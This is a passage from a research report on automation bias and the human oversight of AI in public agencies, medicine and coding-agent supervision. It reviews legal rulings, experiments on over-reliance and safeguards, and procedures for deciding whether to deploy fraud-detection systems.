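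The ruling also does not specify how often people must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. Following it in "almost all" cases is enough, but following it in 70% might not be. It is also less certain that the ruling covers a caseworker who follows their own agency's software. In the SCHUFA case, a separate company produced the score, and an agency that runs its own system has less excuse for being unable to explain it.

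The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 itself in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft of the member states' position dropped the amendment, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their final position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 applies until any amendment takes effect.

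### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

The best-known argument against relying on human oversight is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they can't. As a result, the policies make faulty and controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. This gives agencies and suppliers a false sense of security and lets them blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

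Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main way of regulating these algorithms. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any planned human oversight would work. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification through a democratic process. This reverses the burden of proof, because agencies can now usually assume that a reviewer will catch mistakes until a scandal shows otherwise.

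Johann Laux drew a less pessimistic conclusion from similar evidence in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Democracies don't assume that politicians are reliable, so they limit politicians' terms, make them give reasons and let courts review what they do. Laux argues that institutions can be designed to account for unreliable overseers in the same way.

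In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also accept much of Green's criticism. They agree that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, and they warn that badly designed oversight creates an "illusion of human control" when overseers have the responsibility but no power to prevent harm. But they define oversight more broadly than checking individual outputs. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI report, a system designer might watch for falling accuracy across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain the system. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm. Green's evidence mainly challenges the radiologist's kind of oversight, so it doesn't show that the other two would fail.

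The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Green would allow human oversight that has been shown to work. They differ mostly over whether an agency should need evidence and public approval in advance. The case for requiring evidence is strong. In the experiments on professionals, the share of a system's mistakes that people caught ranged from almost none to most, depending on the task and their experience, so an agency can't know how well its own staff will do without testing them.

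The case for public approval is weaker. Cabinet approved Robodebt on the basis of a misleading proposal. A public review might have exposed the problem, but only if the legal advice had also been public. Voters may also approve of a harsh system because it mostly affects people they distrust. Delaying a system to seek public approval also does harm when the system would make fewer mistakes than the officials it assists.

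Overseers can also be useful even if they rarely catch mistakes. A claimant may need someone who can listen to an explanation, accept a late document or make an exception. Article 22 protects this kind of contact by giving people the right to state their point of view. Green's evidence is about how well people oversee algorithms, so it is not a reason to remove the person a claimant can talk to.

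### Human review as an exemption

A dispute over the US Department of Homeland Security shows how human review can help a system avoid other safeguards. In April 2025, the White House's budget office issued a memo that sets minimum safeguards for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, as *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) explains. Agencies must assess a system's effects on privacy and civil rights, train staff adequately, let affected people appeal, and give the public a way to comment. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

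The memo defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. According to Froude, the department's latest inventory lists several tools that are presumed high-impact under the memo, but the department says they aren't high-impact because staff don't rely fully on their output. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, and wrote the article in a personal capacity. The article is openly hostile to the department's immigration policy, but its argument about human review doesn't depend on that hostility.

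One of the tools, a surveillance tower on the border, detects moving objects, estimates whether they are people and alerts agents. The department argues that the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

The department has a point about false alerts, since an agent who arrives to find a cow can see that the system was wrong. But nobody checks the places where the tower raised no alert, and a correct alert can still determine whom the agents stop. The tower may therefore be a principal basis for where agents are sent, even if it isn't the basis for what they do there.

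Froude also makes the broader claim that people cannot review an AI's output without being influenced by it. That may be true, but an output can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. It would help to know how often agents ignore an alert and how often they go out without one. If they respond to nearly every alert and rarely go out without one, the department's position would be hard to defend, for much the same reason that SCHUFA lost its case.

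The exemption is also circular. The department avoids the safeguards by citing its human reviewers, but one of those safeguards is adequate training for the reviewers. An agency that claims an exemption because people review the output should have to show that the review works.

### Supervising AI agents

AI agents make oversight harder because they carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing a program and running it, without a person directing each one. The user may have to approve each step, approve a whole series at once or judge only the finished work.

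Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents wear down the human attention needed to oversee them. Users who repeatedly approve requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop checking closely what they approve. Agents also produce plans, explanations and results faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers saved time by assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, some of them about older kinds of automation, so it doesn't establish how quickly attention declines with agents.

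Approving an agent's steps in bulk is risky. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one step is wrong is 39%. If the user checks each step and catches 80% of mistakes, the chance that one gets through falls to about 10%. If the user approves all 50 steps together and catches only 30% of mistakes, that chance is about 30%. But at two minutes a step, careful checking takes an hour and 40 minutes, which may be longer than doing the task without the agent.

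*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people supervise a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants used the agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious fault that made an automatic test fail, and in two it had a hidden fault that the test didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions and that passing it didn't guarantee the code met every requirement.

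Participants fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 attempts they tried to check the code beyond running the required test, but often in ways that couldn't have revealed the fault, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work.

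One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all the tasks, participants who missed the hidden fault had mostly failed at this stage:

| What happened | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Relied on the required test alone | 6 |
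| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |

Only some of these failures fit the narrow account of automation bias. A fairly clear case is a participant who accepted the code because it passed a test they knew was incomplete. Someone who tested carefully for the wrong problem didn't defer to the agent, and may have lacked the skill. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

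Participants did better in the second half of the experiment, after seeing how they had done in the first. The share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although they were no more likely to make extra checks. They chose their checks better and more often understood the results. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but it also suggests that overseers benefit from finding out what they missed. Few of them find this out in ordinary work.

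An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If it holds up, a reliable agent would be especially hard to supervise, because people would quickly become less alert again as it succeeded after each visible mistake.

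The experiment didn't test bulk approval. Participants reviewed one short function at a time, with the requirements available on request. A person approving dozens of steps at once has more to read and less time for each step, so they would probably miss more. On the other hand, some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered. Participants spent almost 11 minutes per task on average when they fixed a hidden fault, and about six when they missed it. An employer that wants more careful oversight will have to pay for the extra time.

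## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance when a decision is made?

Several safeguards make people reject wrong advice more often, but most of these also make them reject correct advice more often. Few trials report both effects, and hardly any took place in routine work.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies into two groups. The first makes users consider the evidence for themselves, for instance by having them decide before they see the system's answer. The second helps users judge how reliable the system is, through explanations or displays of its confidence. These groups match the two explanations of automation bias, that people are saving effort and that they trust the system too much.

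Suppose a remedy makes people reject an extra share a of wrong outputs and an extra share b of right ones, and the system is wrong in a share e of cases. If rejecting a wrong output always leads to a right decision, and rejecting a right output to a wrong one, the share of right decisions changes by:

e × a − (1 − e) × b

For example, a warning might lead people to reject an extra 20% of wrong outputs and an extra 5% of right ones. If half of the outputs are wrong, as in some experiments, the warning improves results by 7.5 percentage points. If only 5% are wrong, the warning makes results almost 4 points worse.

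### Training and warnings

Training can teach people where a system tends to fail and how to check it, but the evidence that this reduces errors is mixed. In the flight simulations described earlier, training reduced only errors of commission among students and made no difference to professional aircrews. Results are also mixed for medical training that does not involve AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals taught about errors in reasoning made fewer diagnostic mistakes on written cases. In another study, training medical students to stop and reconsider did not reduce their mistakes.

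All the doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a course on AI, and errors planted in the AI's suggestions still misled them. Because the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, it can't show whether training helped. Suppose the trained doctors followed 50% of the wrong suggestions and untrained doctors would have followed 80%. The course would have prevented three in eight of the errors, but the trial's results would have been the same if it had prevented none. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not. They would also have to include correct suggestions, in case the course only makes doctors more suspicious of all suggestions.

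Warnings take less effort to provide than courses. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a warning and two other safeguards on 400 people, who answered hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Everyone first answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer urging them to verify the advice. For others, the researchers highlighted words where the model's uncertainty was high, or gave reasoning that implied an answer without stating it.

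All three remedies reduced over-reliance, but they generally also made people use less of the good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better between the advice and their own answer, and only on the logic questions. Participants tended to gain more confidence when they had made the wrong choice. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) concludes from this experiment that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The experiment asked each person only four questions, so it couldn't show whether people stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day.

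### Personal accountability

People who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to examine it more critically before making it. In Skitka's 2000 study, accountability reduced errors only when participants had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. It is sensible to hold people accountable for accuracy, because rejecting correct advice then counts against them as much as accepting wrong advice.

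Jovchevski and colleagues find Skitka's result persuasive but cite sceptical 1989 work by Tetlock and Boettger. A small incentive may not be enough either, since a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Accountability for accuracy also requires someone to find out which decisions were right. In a benefits office, that may take months or an appeal, and the official may have changed jobs by then.

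### Deciding before seeing the output

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes users think before they accept a system's answer. One common version withholds that answer until users have given their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such designs on people who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. The designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. They mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

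Deciding before seeing the AI's assessment doesn't help much if people abandon their judgment afterwards. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. Officials there see the system's assessment first and then confirm or change it. They reportedly disagree with it in only 3.2% of cases.

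In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI assessed the first two defendants correctly and the third incorrectly. One group judged each defendant before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other group afterwards.

The AI's assessment of the third defendant was wrong. Of those who had not yet seen it, 66% judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. The group that judged first then saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answer. After this step, only 43% of them were correct, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 settled on "medium", halfway between the AI's assessment and the testimony.

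The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer testimony, and the AI was wrong in three of the cases. After seeing the AI's assessments, 31% of the participants who had judged first got all three right, compared with 30% of the others. In both experiments, deciding first led to better initial judgments but did not clearly improve the final ones.

In the first experiment, 63% of people who had seen the AI's assessments correctly judged both cases where the AI was right, compared with 35% of those who judged before seeing the assessments. This gap measures the benefit of good advice, so it doesn't show that deciding first does harm. The difference disappeared in the second experiment.

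Other results are just as mixed. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted defendants' pretrial behaviour most accurately when they gave a judgment both before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists cognitive forcing among the remedies with positive results. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias.

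Requiring people to make more effort can also have side effects. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people who had to write their own response before seeing the AI's suffered just as much from its errors, and they relied on the AI more once they no longer had to write first. The paper suggests requiring the extra step only when the AI isn't highly confident. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), stricter designs have led to better decisions but have been less pleasant to use.

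Having people decide before they see the AI's advice is most burdensome when the software is meant to save time, because someone still has to work through every case. It may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. Agudo and colleagues propose instead that the AI give a second opinion on a human decision, and that another person or a committee settle any disagreement. This would provide an independent look at the evidence but take even more staff time.

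### When explanations help

An explanation can make an answer easier to check or just more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. For instance, a link to official population figures lets a user check a claim about a city's size in seconds, while a paragraph on why the claim is plausible gives the user nothing to check it against.

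*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) supports this distinction. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. In 11 cases, ChatGPT was wrong but the person submitted the right answer, and in 7 of these the person had checked its sources. A larger experiment then varied whether answers came with explanations and clickable sources. Explanations alone made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced over-reliance. Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced it, presumably because they alerted people to a problem.

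Even when explanations improve accuracy, they may not help people detect errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants followed 74.6% of the AI's correct advice with explanations, compared with 69.9% without. They caught 37.7% of its errors with explanations and 40.0% without, which is no clear change. Accuracy rose because the AI was better at the task than most participants. If it had been worse than they were, following it more often could have lowered their accuracy.

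Spitzer and colleagues compared types of explanation in an experiment with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group had no AI. The others saw diagnoses from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats: an answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

| Format | AI's first diagnosis was right | Doctors' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
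| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain answer | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the AI's mistakes. The reasoning clearly did better than the list, but doctors followed wrong diagnoses about as often with it as with a plain answer. The AI was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for this, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong.

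Doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses followed the AI's wrong first choice more often than doctors who saw any other format, even though such lists are meant to keep doctors from settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses may look complete, so doctors stop considering others. The result rests on few errors, since the AI's first diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven cases per format.

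### Displays of confidence

Displaying the system's confidence could reduce both kinds of error, because it can help users decide which outputs to trust more and which to trust less. The confidence must be calibrated, meaning that the system is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. Even then, users may accept the roughly 10% of those answers that are wrong.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research in which AI advice with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than advice without them. But in its own study of people answering questions with AI help, confidence didn't strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

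How uncertainty is displayed also matters. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting uncertain words had the least effect of the three remedies. These highlights mark words the model gave a low probability, which may have little to do with whether the claim is true. For example, "about" might be highlighted because "roughly" was almost as likely, even if the model gave the number that follows a very high probability.

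### The traffic-light trial

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence display on 72 doctors who all had training in AI. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

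Half of the doctors, chosen at random, also received a two-part nudge. They saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a coloured light. According to the trial's registered plan, listed under the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

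Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps. Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge probably helped, but the benefit could range from slight to very large. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show which one worked.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over a trial in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong. If the nudge made no difference when ChatGPT was right, it raised scores by about 15 points when ChatGPT was wrong. If it lowered scores by 4 points when ChatGPT was right, it raised them by about 19 when ChatGPT was wrong. If only 5% of recommendations were wrong, the nudge would raise the average score by 0.8 points in the first case and lower it by 2.8 in the second. A hospital would therefore need separate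 results for right and wrong recommendations before adopting the nudge.

### Does the light move reliance to other machines?

A doctor who rejects a recommendation because the light is red may just be relying on three other models. The light reduces reliance on machines if it makes the doctor look at the evidence again, but a better score doesn't show whether the doctor did that or just followed the light.

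The traffic-light trial may also have been unusually easy for the raters, because researchers had planted the errors. In ordinary use, the raters would be checking mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. One rater, GPT-5.1, came from the same model family as the adviser and would be more likely to share those mistakes than planted ones. The other two raters might share some of them as well, since models from different companies often make the same errors.

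The greater danger is that a safeguard will reassure people when the AI is wrong. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two assessments of each car by the same AI model, one based on its photographs and one on its specifications. The AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. When they did agree, participants who could see this caught 25.0% of the AI's errors, while those who couldn't caught 37.5%. Participants who saw the agreement also followed more of the AI's correct advice. Seeing the assessments disagree had no effect on participants' decisions.

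Whether the light helps overall depends on how many wrong recommendations the raters mark red. Suppose doctors without the light catch 40% of wrong recommendations. With the light, they catch 90% of those marked red but only 20% of the others, because the other colours reassure them. If the raters mark 80% of wrong recommendations red, doctors will catch 76% of all wrong recommendations. If the raters mark only 20% red, doctors will catch 34%, fewer than without the light.

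Researchers could measure this shift in reliance by deliberately showing some doctors the wrong colour. If doctors shown a false green light missed more errors than doctors shown no light, some of their reliance would have moved to the raters. If they caught just as many, they would still be judging the evidence themselves.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two designs for people who see contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. They don't test either one.

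A reflection machine asks users about their reasoning before they act on a recommendation. It might ask a doctor why the system suggested this diagnosis, whether another would fit, or what is unusual about the patient, and the doctor has to respond before continuing. Defeaters are reasons to doubt a recommendation. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt its basis, such as a blurred scan. A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different conclusion, such as laboratory results that fit another disease better.

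One objection to the reflection machine is that people could over-rely on it too. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it asks questions and doesn't supply facts, so there is less to defer to. Their reply is only partly convincing, because they also want the machine to highlight inconsistencies in the data. A doctor who gets no question about a laboratory result may assume the result is fine, which would be an error of omission.

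They accept that reflection machines don't suit decisions that people must make in seconds, and that answering the questions could become a formality. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the user wrote. These might keep people thinking, but they also slow the decision, even when the recommendation is right.

With too many defeaters, users could become overloaded or learn to ignore the warnings. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to automation bias. But the loan officer discussed earlier already had a reason to think the applicant could repay, and needed an undercutting defeater, a reminder that the system had data on too few applicants with irregular incomes.

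In the radiology experiment, doctors who saw alternative diagnoses followed wrong advice more often, which is some reason to be cautious about rebutting defeaters. But the experiment listed the alternatives below the AI's first choice and often explained why they were less likely, whereas a rebutting defeater would argue for the alternative. A trial of defeaters should include cases where the AI is right, because a persuasive argument for the wrong disease could mislead a doctor who would otherwise have accepted the correct diagnosis.

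### Tests in routine work

Most of the trials described here used simulations, written cases or online tasks. Bo and colleagues cite a test closer to ordinary use, a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' over-reliance on wrong guidance from a language model.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and give feedback on its behaviour. The researchers didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors missed, so the study can't show whether any design reduced over-reliance.

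The study does show a problem that a short experiment would probably miss. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. Changes to the software helped somewhat. A filter let them choose which conversations to review, which made the work more interesting, and they valued being able to share examples with one another. But they remained unsure whether their corrections mattered, and Faas and colleagues concluded that a better interface couldn't fix that. Tutors would need to see how their corrections affected the assistant and the students who used it.

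## How could a public body decide whether and how to deploy AI?

A public body can rule out automation bias in a decision by leaving the decision to people. If it automates, it has to find out how its own staff respond to the system's mistakes and be able to carry on if it switches the system off. Researchers and campaigners have published plenty of advice on how to do this, but there is little evidence on whether it works.

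### Should the agency automate at all?

Strauß regards automation as a choice and quotes another author's view that "there should be reasons" for it. If nobody can give any plausible ones, he thinks the organisation should question the plan and examine its wider harm to society.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) gives US states a procedure for making this choice. The Federation, a science policy think tank, complains that too many officials jump to how they will use AI before asking why, or whether they should. It recommends four steps:

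1. The agency consults the people a system would affect, names the problem it wants to solve and asks which solutions without AI they would prefer.
2. It publishes an impact assessment and invites comments. The assessment covers the evidence that the system works, its likely harms, the alternatives, and whether meaningful human oversight is feasible.
3. It goes ahead only if the evidence shows that the benefits substantially outweigh the harms.
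4. It reviews the system within two years of first use and regularly after that, and stops using it if it no longer meets this standard.

The Federation would also ban some uses outright, including emotion recognition and predictive policing.

A bad choice can be expensive. The Federation reports that Michigan abandoned a $47 million system for detecting unemployment fraud after finding a false positive rate of 93%. The state paid $20 million to settle a lawsuit and spent another $78 million on a new system. The 93% is presumably the share of accusations that were wrong, since a system that accused 93% of honest claimants would have been shut down almost immediately.

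Srinivasan and Laird (2025) give similar advice in *To AI or Not to AI*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. They want agencies to compare AI with other options. For example, an agency that receives many incorrect benefit claims might compare an AI fraud score with a clearer application form. They would judge the AI option on four criteria: the evidence that it works for this purpose, the quality of the data, the agency's readiness to run and monitor it, and the results of a risk assessment. Virginia already requires its agencies to determine that AI is the best of several options. But an agency that wants the system can easily satisfy such a rule on paper if it also writes the comparison.

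Srinivasan and Laird add a rule of thumb that AI is good at repetitive tasks and bad at predicting social outcomes, such as who will reoffend or abuse a child. AI has improved a great deal since they wrote this in March 2025, but a better model doesn't help much if the agency's records don't contain the facts that determine the outcome.

The campaign group TechTonic Justice goes further. Its *Decision Guide for Considering AI Use* rejects any use of AI to cut benefits or accuse low-income people of fraud, on the grounds that such systems have failed repeatedly. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic discrimination, finds it difficult to say whether governments should use algorithms to detect fraud at all, and suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to prevent fraud. Amsterdam's city government, by contrast, argued in a letter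 of October 2023 that giving up algorithms altogether is neither possible nor desirable, because the city would lose benefits such as early help for people getting into serious debt.

An agency can settle much of this disagreement by deciding on one use at a time, and it can automate ways of helping people before it automates accusations. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* (2025), Amsterdam has used an algorithm since July 2025 to pick out requests for local tax relief that qualify. An official always makes the final decision. If the tool wrongly picks someone and the official agrees, the city loses a little tax. Automation bias could still do harm, because an official might wrongly assume that a request doesn't qualify if the tool hasn't picked it. A poor household would then pay tax it doesn't owe, but it wouldn't have been accused of fraud.

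### Strauß's four-level review

In his 2021 article, Strauß proposes a regular review of AI systems in use. Reviewers examine the system's input, its output and the action that follows, and check each of them at four levels:

- *Explicability*: can people understand how the system behaves?
- *Validity*: does it work correctly and produce accurate information?
- *Plausibility*: do the results make sense to the people who use them, and can they trace how the system arrived at them?
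- *Acceptability*: do the system and its results suit the setting, including its legal and ethical requirements?

The reviewers must understand what the system does in its setting, but they don't have to be developers. Ideally, there is more than one reviewer. They go on to the next level only when no significant doubt remains. Any doubt leads to an in-depth review of the whole system, including its design, ideally by a board with technical, organisational, legal and ethical expertise. If the doubt is legal or ethical, the organisation takes the system out of operation until the review is finished.

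Strauß also recommends frequent in-depth reviews when nothing seems wrong, because some faults, such as the hiring software's preference for bookshelves, don't raise doubts in any individual case.

Under Strauß's rule, Robodebt would have had to wait until somebody settled whether averaging people's income was legal, because government lawyers had advised in 2014 that it wasn't. But the officials who went ahead despite that advice would probably have been in charge of the review too. Strauß doesn't specify who could stop a system against the wishes of the people running it. In a public body, that power should probably lie outside the department that is relying on the savings.

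### The critical AI literacy framework

Strauß included the same four checks in his 2024 framework for critical AI literacy, which he wrote mainly for companies and works councils. The framework has three levels. The technical level, at the bottom, covers where the data come from and what kind of machine learning the system uses. The four checks form the operational level in the middle. The legal and ethical level, at the top, covers whether using the system is lawful, legitimate and necessary.

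The levels help people trace a problem to its cause. For example, if the data are sound but the system is unreliable, the cause may be another program that feeds it information or a type of machine learning that doesn't suit the task. If the results are correct but nobody can tell how the system reached them, the screen may need a better design.

Strauß calls the literacy "critical" because common definitions of AI literacy assume that people will use AI. He wants staff without technical training to be able to conclude that a system isn't suitable. They also need to be able to handle a doubtful result by discarding it or asking for a further review. This depends on the employer too, because a caseworker who recognises a bad score but has no authority to reject it gains little from the training.

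An agency should start with the framework's last question, which is whether AI is necessary. If it finds early on that a clearer form would solve the problem, it needn't spend a year testing whether a fraud score can be explained.

### Applying the review to a fraud score

Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It is considering a system that flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. The system will correctly flag 900 claims and wrongly flag 4,950. Reviewers could ask questions like these:

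| | Input | Output | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicability | Which records does the system use? | Which entries raised this claimant's score? | What do staff do after a flag? |
| Validity | Are the income records correct and up to date? | How many flagged claims are really fraudulent? | Do staff follow the agency's own rules? |
| Plausibility | Could an ordinary job change look like hidden income? | Would an official who read the file be suspicious? | Does the response fit the strength of the evidence? |
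| Acceptability | May the agency use these data for this purpose? | Does the system flag some groups more often without good reason? | May the agency stop payments before hearing the claimant? |

The supplier could truthfully advertise that the system classifies 95% of claims correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would be correct for about 99%. The share of flagged claims that are fraudulent is a more useful figure. It is 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%, so an official who opened 20 flagged files would expect to find about 17 honest claimants. This should be enough to trigger an in-depth review.

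The board might conclude that the score is a good way to choose which files to read but very poor evidence against any individual claimant. A random selection of 5,850 files would include only about 59 fraudulent claims, compared with 900 in the same number of files selected using the score.

How many people the agency wrongly accuses depends on its staff. If they uphold 90% of the false flags, they accuse 4,455 honest people. If they uphold 20%, they accuse 990. More sceptical staff will probably also dismiss some correct flags, so suppose that they uphold 80% of those instead of 90%:

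| | Staff uphold 90% of all flags | Staff uphold 20% of false flags and 80% of correct ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest people accused | 4,455 | 990 |
| Fraudulent claims caught | 810 | 720 |
| Share of accusations that are correct | 15% | 42% |

The sceptical staff miss 90 more fraudulent claims but spare 3,465 honest people an accusation. Even so, most of their accusations are still wrong. For 95% of them to be correct, the staff would have to uphold fewer than 1% of the false flags, which isn't realistic if they only read each file quickly. The agency would need to collect further evidence, such as payslips, and hear the claimant before accusing anyone.

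Real systems have produced similar results. According to Srinivasan and Laird, a system that California bought during the Covid-19 pandemic led the state to invalidate 1.1 million benefit claims, more than half of them legitimate.

### Trying out the staff and the system together

An AI supplier can't tell an agency whether its staff will uphold 90% of the tool's false flags or 20%. Gavin Ugale (2026), who directs the Program Integrity Alliance, a non-profit concerned with public spending, argues that pilots and audits of fraud detection should examine how people use a tool as well as whether the model is accurate. The National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (2025) reports similar advice from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who wants governments to experiment so that they understand how AI works "in our specific contexts".

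A basic test can be small. The agency could have officials decide, at their normal pace, a set of past claims that it has already fully investigated, including 50 that the system wrongly flags. If they upheld 20% of the false flags, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, so the agency could easily distinguish this rate from 90%. Another group should decide the same claims without the flags, because officials may suspect some honest claimants even without the software.

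Amsterdam tested an algorithm called Smart Check on real applicants for social assistance. It used 15 pieces of information to label each application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label. According to the Algorithm Register, the pilot ran from April to July 2023, and the city would decide afterwards whether the new way of working was better for its residents.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, part of an investigation by several news organisations, found that city officials had gone to great lengths to make the system fair and were confident that they had succeeded. When early tests revealed bias, they revised the algorithm. But according to a description of the reporting project on the Rainforest Journalism Fund website, some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. Guo and Geiger (2025), in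 *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, treat this as a failure and ask whether such programs can ever be fair.

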